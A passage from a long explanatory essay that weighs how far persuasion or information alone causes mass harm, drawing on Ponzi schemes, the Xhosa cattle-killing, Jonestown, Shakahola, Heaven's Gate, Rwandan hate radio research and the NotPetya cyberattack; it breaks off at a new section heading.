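One reason is that a Ponzi scheme mostly moves wealth from one person to another, as Reis's fraud did. A few thousand Albanians became richer and many more became poorer, which ruined families without destroying much of the country's productive capacity. The funds had also deposited large sums in state banks, which faced strict lending limits and used the money to buy government debt, so the deposits did not feed a credit boom that could collapse. The government also refused to compensate investors from the budget, which was hard on them but spared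 taxpayers an enormous bill.

These conclusions rest on poor data, since Albania had no proper national accounts. They also leave out the lives lost and most of the hardship. Jarvis expected the funds' assets to cover less than a tenth of what they owed.

### Madoff's larger fraud

The American financier Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades until it collapsed in December 2008. *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report* (Picard, 2026), by the lawyer recovering the customers' money, puts their recognised claims at 20.3 billion dollars. That is about 17 times what the Albanian funds owed in November 1996, yet no riots followed and no government fell.

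Madoff's customers had institutions that Albanians lacked. A court sentenced Madoff to 150 years in prison, while Kademi received three years and four months. An industry insurance fund advanced up to $500,000 per account, and Picard had recovered about $15.4 billion by March 2026. *Justice Department's 10th Distribution Brings Total Provided to Over $4.3B* reports that 40,930 victims received payments from a separate pool of forfeited money and have now recovered almost 94 per cent of their losses.

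Repayment alone cannot explain the calm, because it came years later. Investors at first expected to recover about five cents on the dollar, according to Fortune (2016). But they could take their claims to a working court, whereas Albanians had good reason to distrust their judges and believed their government had colluded with the swindlers.

Apart from their institutions, the two cases differ in how concentrated the losses were. Madoff's losses were a tiny share of the American economy, and his victims lived in 127 countries. Albania's victims made up a large part of a small country's population. Many had sold their homes or livestock to invest, and they lost their money within a few months of one another.

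## The Xhosa cattle-killing, Jonestown and Shakahola

In 1856 and 1857, many of the Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because of a prophecy that the dead would return with new herds. The prophecy came from Nongqawuse, a girl in her mid-teens who had no money, soldiers or official position.

*The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that about 85 per cent of adult Xhosa men obeyed the prophetess Nongqawuse between April 1856 and May 1857. They slaughtered some 400,000 cattle and destroyed their corn. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. The cattle figure comes from a letter by the colonial official Charles Brownlee, written four months before the killing ended. The number of deaths comes from a Cape newspaper and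 an Anglican bishop. Both are estimates made at the time, not counts, though Peires reached similar totals himself.

Three modern sects also ended in mass death: Peoples Temple at Jonestown in Guyana, Heaven's Gate in California, and the Good News International Church in Kenya's Shakahola forest. Jonestown and Shakahola involved violence as well as preaching, so it is harder to tell how many deaths persuasion caused there.

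### From two girls to a nation

The best-known Xhosa account is by William Gqoba, a newspaper editor who collected elders' memories and published them in 1888. Bradford and Qotole reprint and translate it in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*. In Gqoba's telling, Nongqawuse and a younger girl were keeping birds off the crops when two strangers appeared and gave the names of men long dead. They said the whole nation would rise from the dead if people killed all their cattle, which witchcraft had defiled. They also told people to stop planting, dig new grain pits, and build new houses and cattle-folds.

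The girls' families laughed at them. The strangers came back the next day and told the girls to have the elders summon the chiefs. Mhlakaza, who was Nongqawuse's uncle according to Peires and her father according to Gqoba, took some men to the river, but the strangers did not show themselves and spoke only to the girls, who passed on what they said. The Xhosa king, Sarhili, sent a minor chief to look, but he saw nothing either. The girls said the spirits would not appear until all the chiefs came. Sarhili then sent messengers across the country.

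Like Sir William Waterlow in 1924, Sarhili could get answers only from the people whose story he was checking. Each failed check also ended in a demand for a larger audience.

Gqoba then describes a great gathering of the chiefs' envoys at the river. They were thirsty but afraid of the water, and Nongqawuse told them that anyone free of witchcraft could drink safely. One chief's son threw off his blanket and drank. Then the crowd heard huge rocks crashing down, and the visions began. Gqoba treats this meeting as the origin of the mass movement, but Bradford and Qotole point out that documents from the time do not support him, and his account may be a story that believers told afterwards.

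The role of the king, Sarhili, is better documented. Peires calls his support crucial, and according to one report from 1856, he was killing cattle faster than his people could eat the meat. At first he may have slaughtered only the herds in which disease had appeared, and he kept his corn. He seems to have committed himself gradually, as many of his subjects did.

### Why so many believed her

Lungsickness, a contagious disease that destroys the lungs of cattle, reached the Cape in 1853 on a ship carrying Friesian bulls. By early 1855 it had spread to the independent Xhosa country east of the Kei river. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle, and by August 1856 the Xhosa had sold more than 100,000 hides. Owners fenced off their herds, burned the surrounding pasture and drove the animals into the mountains. None of this worked reliably, because an infected animal could look healthy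 for months.

Peires argues that the cattle-killing could not have happened without the epidemic. The epidemic was not a sufficient cause, since the same disease spread all over Africa and nothing similar followed anywhere else. In Xhosaland it struck people who had lost much of their land in a long series of defeats by the British, the latest in 1853. Many now lived on poor, crowded land or worked for settlers. A drought in the summer of 1855–6 made things worse, while rumours that Russia had beaten Britain in the Crimea gave people hope.

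At least five other prophets were active before Nongqawuse, during 1855, in the areas with sick cattle. They taught that the Russians were Xhosa warriors who had died and were now coming to free their people. Like her, they ordered people to kill their cattle, stop planting and give up witchcraft.

Her message also fitted what people already believed. The Xhosa thought that the dead stayed close to the living and punished wrongdoing by sending sickness, often to cattle. The usual remedy was to sacrifice an animal. Diviners were believed to have died and come back to life during their training. Many also believed that the first people and cattle had emerged from a cavern under the earth, which might open again. William Philip, whose parents had been believers, wrote that Nongqawuse was only "setting a spark to things that were already known concerning the ancestors". Christianity contributed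 as well. Peires sees the movement as a mixture of Christian and older ideas, and Gqoba called Nongqawuse's followers her Christian converts.

Mercier and Altay's view that behaviour often comes first, and the false belief follows as its justification, explains the start of the movement quite well. Before Nongqawuse spoke, many Xhosa were already slaughtering their herds to avoid losing them to the disease, and a man who expects his cattle to die gives up little by killing them. The view explains less well why people destroyed stored corn and left their fields unplanted, since no epidemic forced them to. Phatho's men bought new spades and hoes for the age to come, then refused to use them that spring. People who had lost their cattle might still have lived on grain, so the ban on planting probably did as much as the slaughter to cause the famine.

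### How believers explained the failures

The prophets first promised the resurrection for 16 August 1856. When nothing happened, Sarhili announced that people had sold cattle instead of sacrificing them. Nongqawuse added that an animal's "breath", the bellow it gives when stabbed in a sacrifice, had to go up to the spirits so that the animal could rise again. Until then, according to one magistrate, her message had been to get rid of the cattle "either by slaughtering or by sale". The new explanation changed the rule after people had followed it and made obedience more expensive. Before, a believer could sell an ox and buy food with the money, but now he had to sacrifice it first and sell the hide for next to nothing.

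Believers then wondered whether they had been wrong to leave out the whites. They told settlers to kill their cattle too, and urged a missionary to give up witchcraft. When the settlers ignored them, believers decided that whites could not be saved, because they had killed the Son of God.

As further dates passed, up to February 1857, believers increasingly blamed the Xhosa who had refused to kill their cattle, known as *amagogotya*, a nickname for those who would not obey a seer. Believers had at first thought that a man who killed his cattle earned only his own place in the new world. They now thought that one man's refusal could keep the dead from rising for everyone, which gave them a reason to put pressure on neighbours who refused.

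This kind of excuse is hard to refute, because as long as one cow was alive somewhere, nobody could show that the prophecy had failed under the conditions it set. The Xhosa had heard something similar a few years earlier from Mlanjeni, a prophet who had promised to turn British bullets into water. When this failed, he blamed young warriors who had broken his ban on sex before battle. A man who had killed most of his herd also had a strong motive to accept the next explanation, since otherwise he had ruined his family for nothing. The movement ended when the believers were starving and had nothing left to kill. Neither the king nor the colonial government had stopped it.

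Refusing to kill one's cattle carried some danger. Chief Mhala took a man's slaughtered cattle as proof that he had given up witchcraft, so a man who kept his herd alive came under suspicion. There is also some evidence that the Xhosa had executed several people as witches while trying to stop the epidemic. Still, about 15 per cent of men refused, and no armed force compelled the other 85 per cent to comply.

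### Objections, and the colony's share of the blame

Bradford and Qotole dispute several parts of Peires's explanation. Peires argues that Mhlakaza, not Nongqawuse, was the main driver of the movement. They think this undervalues her, and place her in a long line of Xhosa seers whom historians have neglected. They also doubt that the epidemic mattered as much as Peires claims, because Gqoba and the men who debated his account in 1888 mentioned it in a single sentence and wrote far more about *ubuthi*, the poison or harmful charms that witches were supposed to use. They date the movement's start to 1850, before the disease arrived.

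The argument about poison does little to weaken Peires's case. The Xhosa believed that witches caused cattle to die, so an epidemic may itself have produced the talk of witchcraft. The earlier date is a more serious problem. If people were already expecting Judgement Day in 1850, the epidemic cannot have created that hope, though it could still explain why the later prophets told them to kill cattle.

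Blame for the wider catastrophe has been a political question from the start. Sir George Grey, the governor of the Cape, accused the chiefs of starving their own people to drive them into war. By the 1980s most Xhosa believed that Grey had tricked their ancestors into killing their cattle. Peires rejects both stories, and Bradford and Qotole call the charge of a war plot spurious. Grey's government used the charge to justify seizing most of the Xhosa's remaining land. By the end of 1857, 29,142 Xhosa had registered for labour in the colony, and Grey had opposed a private committee that was trying to feed the starving.

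The prophecy was therefore the main cause of the destruction of the food, but not of everything that followed. Some of the 400,000 cattle would have died of lungsickness anyway, and a more generous government could have kept more people alive. Grey decided to take the land, and the colony had the soldiers to enforce his decision.

Nongqawuse's own contribution is harder to measure. Five other prophets had said nearly the same thing, so another might have taken her place, but none of them had persuaded the king. She and her uncle had an enormous effect using little besides words, but much of that effect came from the authority that Sarhili and the chiefs already had.

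### Jonestown

Jim Jones, an American preacher, spent two decades building his Peoples Temple before moving about a thousand members to a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Most of them moved in 1977. Jones had the members rehearse mass suicide there, and his staff held their passports and censored their letters.

In November 1978 a US congressman, Leo Ryan, came to investigate, and some residents asked to leave with him. Temple gunmen killed Ryan and four others at a nearby airstrip. Jones then told the assembled community that soldiers would come for them and torture their children, and that they should die first. In all, 918 people died on 18 November, including those at the airstrip and four in Guyana's capital. About 300 were children. Adults gave them poison before taking it themselves.

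On a surviving tape of the final meeting, one woman, Christine Miller, argues that the children deserve to live, and others in the crowd shout her down. Some of them evidently wanted to obey. But armed guards stood around the pavilion, the jungle lay beyond it, and parents who had just watched their children die may have had little wish to resist. None of the children took the poison willingly. Nobody can say how many of the adults did, because doctors carried out only a handful of autopsies.

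Jones's preaching explains why people were in Guyana and why many obeyed him at the end, but it does not account for all the deaths, because he also had guards and had made it very hard to leave. He died with his followers, and nobody outside the settlement intervened in time. Ryan's visit, which should have helped the residents, gave Jones the crisis he had been predicting.

### Shakahola

Paul Mackenzie founded the Good News International Church in 2003, attracted thousands of followers in Nairobi and on the Kenyan coast, and preached on television. According to *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, he taught that education was evil, that medicine was against doctrine and that digital identity cards were the mark of the devil. Followers who accepted these teachings had already given up contact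 with the teachers and doctors most likely to notice a starving child.

allAfrica's *Witness in Shakahola Trial Detail Child Neglect and Isolation Claims* (2026) reports the testimony of Agnes Jumba, who came to the ministry through these broadcasts. She later moved her child to Mackenzie's settlement in the Shakahola forest, knowing that it had no schools. Television could recruit people, but the mass starvation took place on his 800-acre ranch, where he and his assistants controlled daily life.

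There he told his followers to fast to death in order to meet Jesus. Prosecutors said children were to die first, then teenagers, women and men. Mackenzie planned to go last. Police had already arrested him twice, according to allAfrica's *Kenyan Cult Leader, Assistants Guilty On All Charges Over 191 Starvation Deaths* (2026). After the first arrest, in 2017, a court acquitted him of radicalisation. The second, in 2019, was over the deaths of two children at Shakahola, and he got bail. Police ended the fasting in April 2023 after a rights group tipped them off.

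Kenya's human rights commission put the death toll at 429 in 2024, and in January 2026 prosecutors charged Mackenzie over 52 more bodies from a nearby village. The two figures total 481, but allAfrica's *Verdict attendu ce lundi dans le procès de Paul MacKenzie* (2026) gives more than 530. Investigators have not identified all the victims, and some children are still missing.

Four Kenyan courts gave their verdicts on him within six weeks in late 2026.

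| Date | Charges | Verdict on Mackenzie |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Murder of 190 children and one adult | Guilty on all counts, with 28 others; sentenced to 200 years on 6 November |
| 25 November | Child cruelty and assault | Guilty of five counts of cruelty and one of assault; not guilty of child torture |
| 26 November | Organised crime, radicalisation and terrorism offences | Guilty on all five counts |
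| 27 November | Manslaughter of adult followers | Guilty over 123 deaths, with 29 others; 60 defendants acquitted |

Appeals in the murder case are under way, and one of Mackenzie's lawyers has said he will appeal against the manslaughter conviction after sentencing. Prosecutors plan to challenge the 60 acquittals. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) repeats an unconfirmed report that the court cleared him over 115 other deaths.

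Mackenzie says that he forced nobody to fast. In the murder trial, the defence argued that the children had starved themselves voluntarily, but Judge Diana Kavedza rejected this, according to allAfrica's *Court Convicts All 29 Shakahola Accused of Murder* (2026). She found that the group used violence against children who refused to fast or tried to escape. Of the 191 victims, eight died by strangulation, suffocation or blows and 183 starved, according to allAfrica's *Paul Mackenzie Sentenced to 200 Years in Prison Over Shakahola Deaths* (2026). The starvation deaths don't show that persuasion alone killed these victims, because all but one of the 183 were children, and small children starve when adults withhold food. Mackenzie persuaded the parents, who used their power over their children.

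It is less clear that persuasion alone killed the adults. The New Statesman reports testimony that Mackenzie beat people to death for opposing his teachings, so some adults may have fasted out of fear. But the magistrate in the manslaughter trial convicted him mainly for what he had said and organised. He had told people to fast, set the order of deaths and sent people to secluded places to die. A defence lawyer, quoted in allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026), objected: "Why should one person be held responsible for the individual choices of others?" That is a reasonable question about blame, but a weaker objection to the claim that he caused the deaths, because 123 adults would very probably not have gone into a forest and starved without him.

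The responsibility of Mackenzie's co-defendants was less clear to the courts. allAfrica's *Mackenzie, Spouse, Second-in-Command Convicted On All Five Counts in Shakahola Terrorism Case* (2026) reports that the magistrate in the terrorism case convicted nine people of radicalising others and acquitted 22. Many of the accused had also been his followers, and some had lost several of their own children.

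More than three years after the police arrived, Kavedza noted that most of those convicted of murder still held the beliefs that had led to the killings. She gave this as a reason not to impose the death penalty, since it might not deter people who saw death as the way to heaven.

### Heaven's Gate

In March 1997 police found Marshall Applewhite, the leader of Heaven's Gate, and 38 of his followers dead in a rented house near San Diego. They had killed themselves over several days, believing that a spacecraft travelling behind the Hale-Bopp comet would take their souls to a higher level of existence.

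Of the four movements, this one came nearest to persuasion without force. All the dead were adults. The group had no armed guards, its members earned money by designing websites for outside clients, and many people had left without anyone stopping them. Several of those who died recorded cheerful farewell messages. These are some evidence of consent, but people who have lived under one teacher for decades may say what he has taught them to say.

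Heaven's Gate also had to explain a failed prediction. In the 1970s Applewhite and his co-founder, Bonnie Nettles, had taught that a spacecraft would collect their followers alive. But Nettles died of cancer in 1985. Applewhite then taught that the body was only a vehicle, which the soul could leave behind. The new doctrine allowed the group to keep its belief and made suicide thinkable, much as the Xhosa explanation for the failure of August 1856 kept the prophecy alive and made it more destructive.

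Applewhite had spent more than twenty years on this. The group may once have had about 200 members, and most drifted away long before 1997. Those who remained were the most committed, so their obedience is weak evidence of what he could have persuaded an ordinary audience to do.

### Numbers, isolation and force

The three sects were small, partly because their leaders needed followers who lived together and heard little from anyone else, which limited how many people they could control. The largest death tolls from closed sects, including the more than 700 people who died in a Ugandan doomsday cult in 2000, have all been below a thousand.

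Force seems to have mattered more in the bigger groups. Applewhite did not need it because nearly everyone with doubts had already left. A settlement of several hundred people includes doubters, as well as children, who cannot leave and do not choose what to believe. Children made up about a third of the dead at Jonestown and three-fifths of the 314 people for whose deaths Kenyan courts have convicted Mackenzie. This is only a rough pattern from a few cases, but it suggests that persuasion alone has seldom led large numbers of people to kill themselves.

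The Xhosa do not fit this pattern, because they were not a closed group, they could talk to sceptical neighbours and missionaries, and far more of them died. Nongqawuse also took months, compared with about two decades for Jones, Mackenzie and Applewhite. The epidemic, the lost wars and older beliefs about the dead had already prepared her audience, and the chiefs carried her message to people she never met.

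Nongqawuse told people to give up their cattle and corn for a short time, after which they would have more than they had ever owned, whereas Jones, Mackenzie and Applewhite told people to die. The 40,000 who starved had been expecting abundance. Her promise was closer to what VEFA offered its investors, and people who would refuse a direct order to kill themselves will take a terrible risk for a promised gain.

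## Hate radio in the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda in 1994, a radio station urged people to kill the Tutsi minority while soldiers and militias were already doing so. Because of this armed force, which Nongqawuse did not have, the case cannot show what persuasion does alone. It is still a good test of what persuasion adds to force, because some villages could receive the station and others nearby could not.

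Most Rwandans were Hutu, and about 10 per cent were Tutsi. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army of Tutsi refugees, invaded from Uganda in October 1990 and signed a peace agreement with the government in August 1993. On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the plane of the Hutu president, Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists took over the government within days and set out to exterminate the Tutsi. By the time the RPF defeated them in July, between 500,000 and a million people had died.

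Two state-backed militias set up roadblocks, handed out weapons and organised massacres down to the village level. Hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in, many with machetes or clubs. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) cites research suggesting that militias and other armed groups were a small minority of the perpetrators but did most of the killing.

### The station and its owners

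Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) went on the air in July 1993. It was nominally private, but President Habyarimana was its largest shareholder, according to the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* (2003). Its founders included Ferdinand Nahimana, a historian who had run the state information office, and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a foreign ministry official. Nahimana wrote editorials and gave journalists texts to read, which would make him close to an actor who used information alone. Barayagwiza did more than spread information. He also led an extremist party, and the trial judges found that he had armed its militia and ordered it to kill Tutsi at roadblocks.

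RTLM needed only two transmitters and a staff of journalists, but it also had the government's help. Gordon Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that it shared many of its staff and much of its equipment with the state station, Radio Rwanda. RTLM played popular music, took listeners' calls and passed on gossip, and it soon had a large audience.

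Before April 1994, RTLM's presenters described Rwandan history as the oppression of Hutus by Tutsi. They treated Tutsi civilians and RPF fighters as one enemy, often called them *inyenzi* (cockroaches), and accused named families of helping the rebels. The information minister, Faustin Rucogoza, complained in October 1993 and later met the station's managers twice. The managers admitted mistakes, but RTLM mocked him on air after the second meeting. He was preparing a case against the station when he and his family were murdered on 7 April 1994.

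After the president's death, RTLM called openly for extermination. Presenters read out names, told killers where to find particular people and gave the licence plate numbers of people trying to escape. They also encouraged Tutsi to come out of hiding or go to the roadblocks, where militiamen killed them.

In 2003 the tribunal convicted Nahimana and Barayagwiza of genocide and of inciting it. Appeal judges overturned many of the convictions in 2007 and cut the sentences to 30 and 32 years, according to the International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*. The legal commentary *Appeals Judgment in Media Case* (2007) explains that the appeal judges held that what happened between 1 January and 6 April 1994 did not amount to incitement to genocide. The trial judges had also found that RTLM contributed, to varying degrees, to some people's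 deaths by broadcasting their names. But a court can link a broadcast to a murder without working out how many people would have joined the killing if the station had never existed.

### Comparing neighbouring villages

Yanagizawa-Drott tried to estimate RTLM's effect on the violence. He could not just compare places with and without reception, because RTLM's founders chose where to put the transmitters. One stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, the political base of leading extremists, and the other in Kigali, the capital. People near the transmitters might have behaved differently from people elsewhere even without the station.

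Rwanda's hills made it possible to get around this problem. An FM signal weakens with distance, and hills can block it. Two villages in the same commune, a local administrative district, might be at the same distance from the transmitter and the same altitude, but a hill might block the signal to only one of them. The hill has no obvious connection with how the villagers felt about Tutsi, so if more people took part in the killing in the village with reception, the radio is a likely reason.

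Yanagizawa-Drott used topographic maps and engineering software to predict RTLM's signal in squares 90 metres wide, then calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive it. To measure participation, he counted the people prosecuted in the local *gacaca* courts, which tried genocide suspects. About 77,000 people faced charges of planning, leading or joining organised attacks, which he calls militia violence. Another 433,000 faced charges of less organised, individual violence.

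In simplified form, his main equation is:

log(people prosecuted in a village) = β × share of the village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

The controls include distance from the transmitter, altitude and how hilly the village is. The commune effect removes whatever villages in the same commune share, so β measures only differences within communes. For all violence, β was between 0.484 and 0.526, which means that full reception raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no reception. Few villages had close to full reception, and the average was 19 per cent. A more typical difference in reception between villages, about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more people prosecuted.

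Yanagizawa-Drott also tested whether other radio had the same effect, and found no significant effect from reception of Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme. This result also helps rule out that radio merely encouraged witnesses to come forward after the war, when Radio Rwanda belonged to the new government. In a separate household survey, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons, which fits what historians know about whom the killers targeted.

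He also found that militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres could hear RTLM, even after he took the village's own reception into account. He found no such spillover for individual violence, or for militia violence beyond 10 kilometres. From these results he estimated how many people would have taken part if RTLM had never broadcast.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Participation attributed to RTLM | Share |
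|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | about 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total (rounded separately) | 510,000 | 51,000 | 9.9% |

Of the 22,000 militia members, direct reception accounts for only about 6,000 and spillovers from nearby villages for 16,000.

The total of 51,000 is uncertain. More than half of it comes from individual violence, for which the evidence is weakest. The effect there is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually require. The spillover estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at about a quarter of the central figure.

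Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that RTLM caused about 50,000 Tutsi deaths, an estimate separate from the 51,000 figure, which does not count deaths. This assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. If militiamen killed more people each than civilians did, the true number could be higher, because the station's estimated effect on militias was larger. It could also be lower, because his calculation does not allow for what the extremists would have done without RTLM. They controlled the government and might have used Radio Rwanda for the same purpose.

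### Changing minds and coordinating action

A broadcast can draw people into violence by making them hate or fear the victims. It can also change what they do without changing what they want, by changing what they expect others to do. An earlier version of the study, *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012), includes a model in which mass media increase violence partly by making it easier for people to coordinate.

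Suppose three men want to loot a neighbour's farm, but each is afraid to go unless the other two come. If each learns privately that the police will not interfere, all three may still stay home because none knows whether the others have heard. If they learn it from a station that the whole village listens to, each can assume the others know too, and they all go, even though the broadcast has not made any of them hate the neighbour more.

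Listeners learned from RTLM that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and that the new rulers would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was believable because soldiers and militiamen were killing thousands of Hutu opponents. Part of what looks like persuasion was therefore accurate information about who held armed power.

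The village data give some support to the idea of coordination. Militia violence hardly rose where a small share of the village had reception, but rose sharply once that share passed a certain level. This fits the idea that people joined because they thought many others would. If the broadcasts had changed each listener's mind separately, violence should have risen more steadily. But the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive, and Yanagizawa-Drott says he cannot separate coordination from news spreading by word of mouth.

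Other results could equally reflect persuasion. The broadcasts had a weaker effect where more Hutu heads of household had been to primary school, perhaps because they could read newspapers with views opposed to RTLM's. The broadcasts also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up a larger share of the population. Civilians there may have thought attacking was more dangerous.

### What perpetrators said

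In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus rejects the popular idea that radio was the main cause of the violence. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85 per cent of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said they had been recruited face to face, usually by an official, another leading local figure or a group of violent men.

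These convicts may have lied, but they had a reason to exaggerate the radio's influence, since blaming it would have made them look less guilty. Their answers are also compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's spillovers. If a militia leader listened to RTLM and then drove to the next village to recruit, his recruits could truthfully say that the radio had not persuaded them. Local leaders could pass the message on to people who never heard the broadcasts, much as the chiefs had spread Nongqawuse's prophecy.

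The 15 per cent who said radio led them to take part had, on average, committed more violence and were more often leaders. The most committed killers may have been the most likely to listen, so Straus does not claim that radio made them more violent.

His stronger objection is about timing. Most of the killing took place in April, but most of the extreme broadcasts that the tribunal cited date from 13 May or later, too late to have caused it. Earlier calls to kill may be missing from the record, though, because only four of the 34 broadcasts whose transcripts he analysed definitely came from the first month of the genocide.

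Straus also compared when violence began in different regions with four possible maps of RTLM's range, and none matched well. He had less information for these maps than Yanagizawa-Drott, who obtained technical details from a government agency. The two also disagree about the transmitters. Yanagizawa-Drott gives the one on Mount Muhe 1,000 watts, ten times the power of the one in Kigali, but a technician told the tribunal that the Muhe transmitter was the weaker of the two. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott's map exaggerates reception in the west.

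Straus concludes that RTLM's effects were marginal and depended on circumstances. The station helped extremist leaders coordinate, showed who held power and encouraged some of the most violent men. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a post on the political science blog Good Authority, points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate does not refute this view. The estimate measures what the radio added in a country already at war, and cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

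### Reception and listening

Danning wrote his critique while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation with an obvious interest in showing that hateful speech seldom causes violence. His main objection is still reasonable. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM at home, not whether they listened. Rwandans also heard the radio in bars, taxis and markets, and many worked on hillsides, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard.

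But this objection does not explain Yanagizawa-Drott's result very well. If people heard the station wherever they lived, villages with good and bad reception should have had similar numbers of killers. Mixing up listeners and non-listeners would normally make an effect look smaller, so the objection is a better reason to think he underestimated the radio's influence than to think it had none.

Danning also tested whether radio reception helped to predict which villages had more perpetrators. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this with many random divisions. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more perpetrators 64.4 per cent of the time with the radio variable and 64.5 per cent of the time without it.

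This is a reason for caution, but a real cause can add little to a prediction when villages differ in many other ways. Danning's test also seems to have used only reception in the village itself, while most of the estimated effect on militias came from neighbouring villages. In his summary for FIRE, *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, he accepts that some broadcasts directly helped people who were already killing, and that the test does not prove that RTLM had no effect.

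Danning also reports a result that casts more doubt on the 10 per cent estimate. Nyseth Brehm (2017) analysed the same data by commune and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. A commune contains many neighbouring villages, so large spillovers should appear in the commune-level data. But comparing whole communes loses the main advantage of the original method, which was to compare similar villages within them. In earlier work, she had found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage.

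There is fairly good evidence that RTLM helped killers find victims, mainly in and around Kigali, and that it encouraged some local leaders. It may also have made the violence start earlier. The claim that it caused a tenth of all participation is plausible but unsettled, because it depends on one careful study that others have not confirmed. Even if the estimate is right, about nine out of ten participants would have taken part without the station.

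### Evidence from other countries

Studies of other media suggest that the audience matters as much as the message. Danning describes a study by Adena and colleagues (2015), which found that Nazi radio led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak. In the United States, Chan and colleagues found that the spread of broadband internet increased racial hate crimes only in areas that already had more racism. Both results fit Straus's finding that radio in Rwanda mattered most to men who were already extreme.

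Research on mobile phones helps separate the effects of easier communication from those of propaganda, because a phone network carries no single message. Several studies that Danning cites found that better coverage was associated with more collective violence in Africa, which suggests that easier communication can help attackers organise even without propaganda. But better coverage was associated with fewer attacks on government and coalition troops in Iraq, and with less violence in Myanmar. Phones can also help people warn one another or report an attacker.

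### The decision not to jam the station

Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, asked other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated this would cost about $4 million. American officials decided against jamming, which opponents argued would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and freedom of speech. The station kept broadcasting until the RPF took power in mid-July.

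If RTLM did recruit 51,000 people, jamming it from the start would have cost less than 80 dollars per recruit. But most of the killing was over within about a month, so a decision to jam it that took even a few weeks would have come too late for most of the victims.

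## NotPetya and other destructive cyberattacks

A destructive cyberattack works mostly through machines, which run the code that reaches them without choosing to, whereas the Rwandan radio station RTLM could do harm only through listeners who chose to act on what they heard.

On 27 June 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware through updates to a Ukrainian accounting package. It spread to at least 64 countries, according to a case summary by the New Jersey Courts, and halted port terminals, vaccine production and hospital computers. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history", and the usual damage estimate is $10 billion.

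### How it spread

Ukrainian businesses used the accounting package M.E.Doc to file their taxes. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), puts its users at about a million businesses, or 80 per cent of the country's total. The attackers stole a password from an employee of the small firm that made M.E.Doc, got into a server that nobody had updated for four years, and hid a backdoor in the firm's updates. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, found that they had had access since at least 14 April, more than ten weeks before the attack. Customers had no reason to suspect the updates, which came from the real supplier, much as Reis's banknotes came from the real printer.

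Once inside an office network, NotPetya spread in two main ways. One used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the tool and kept the flaw secret for five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many organisations had not installed it. The other way used Mimikatz, a program that a French researcher had written to show that Windows kept passwords in a computer's memory. NotPetya could therefore take an administrator's password from a single unpatched machine and use it to get into patched ones.

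The Danish shipping company Maersk, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* that the company had installed the Windows patch. But an administrator with access to almost everything had logged on to the M.E.Doc machine the day before, and NotPetya obtained the administrator's password. It infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers in seven minutes. NotPetya reached about 10,000 machines in ninety seconds at the American drug company Merck, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*.

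Nobody at Maersk or Merck had time to notice that anything was wrong, whereas the moneychangers' teller in Porto had months to notice a problem with Reis's notes. Earlier decisions still mattered, though. Maersk's computer staff had planned and budgeted for a network divided into separate parts, which would have contained the damage, but the work did not count towards their managers' bonuses and nobody carried it out. Banks guesses that tighter limits on administrators' accounts would have kept the number of infected machines to 400 or 500.

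### A ransom note without a ransom

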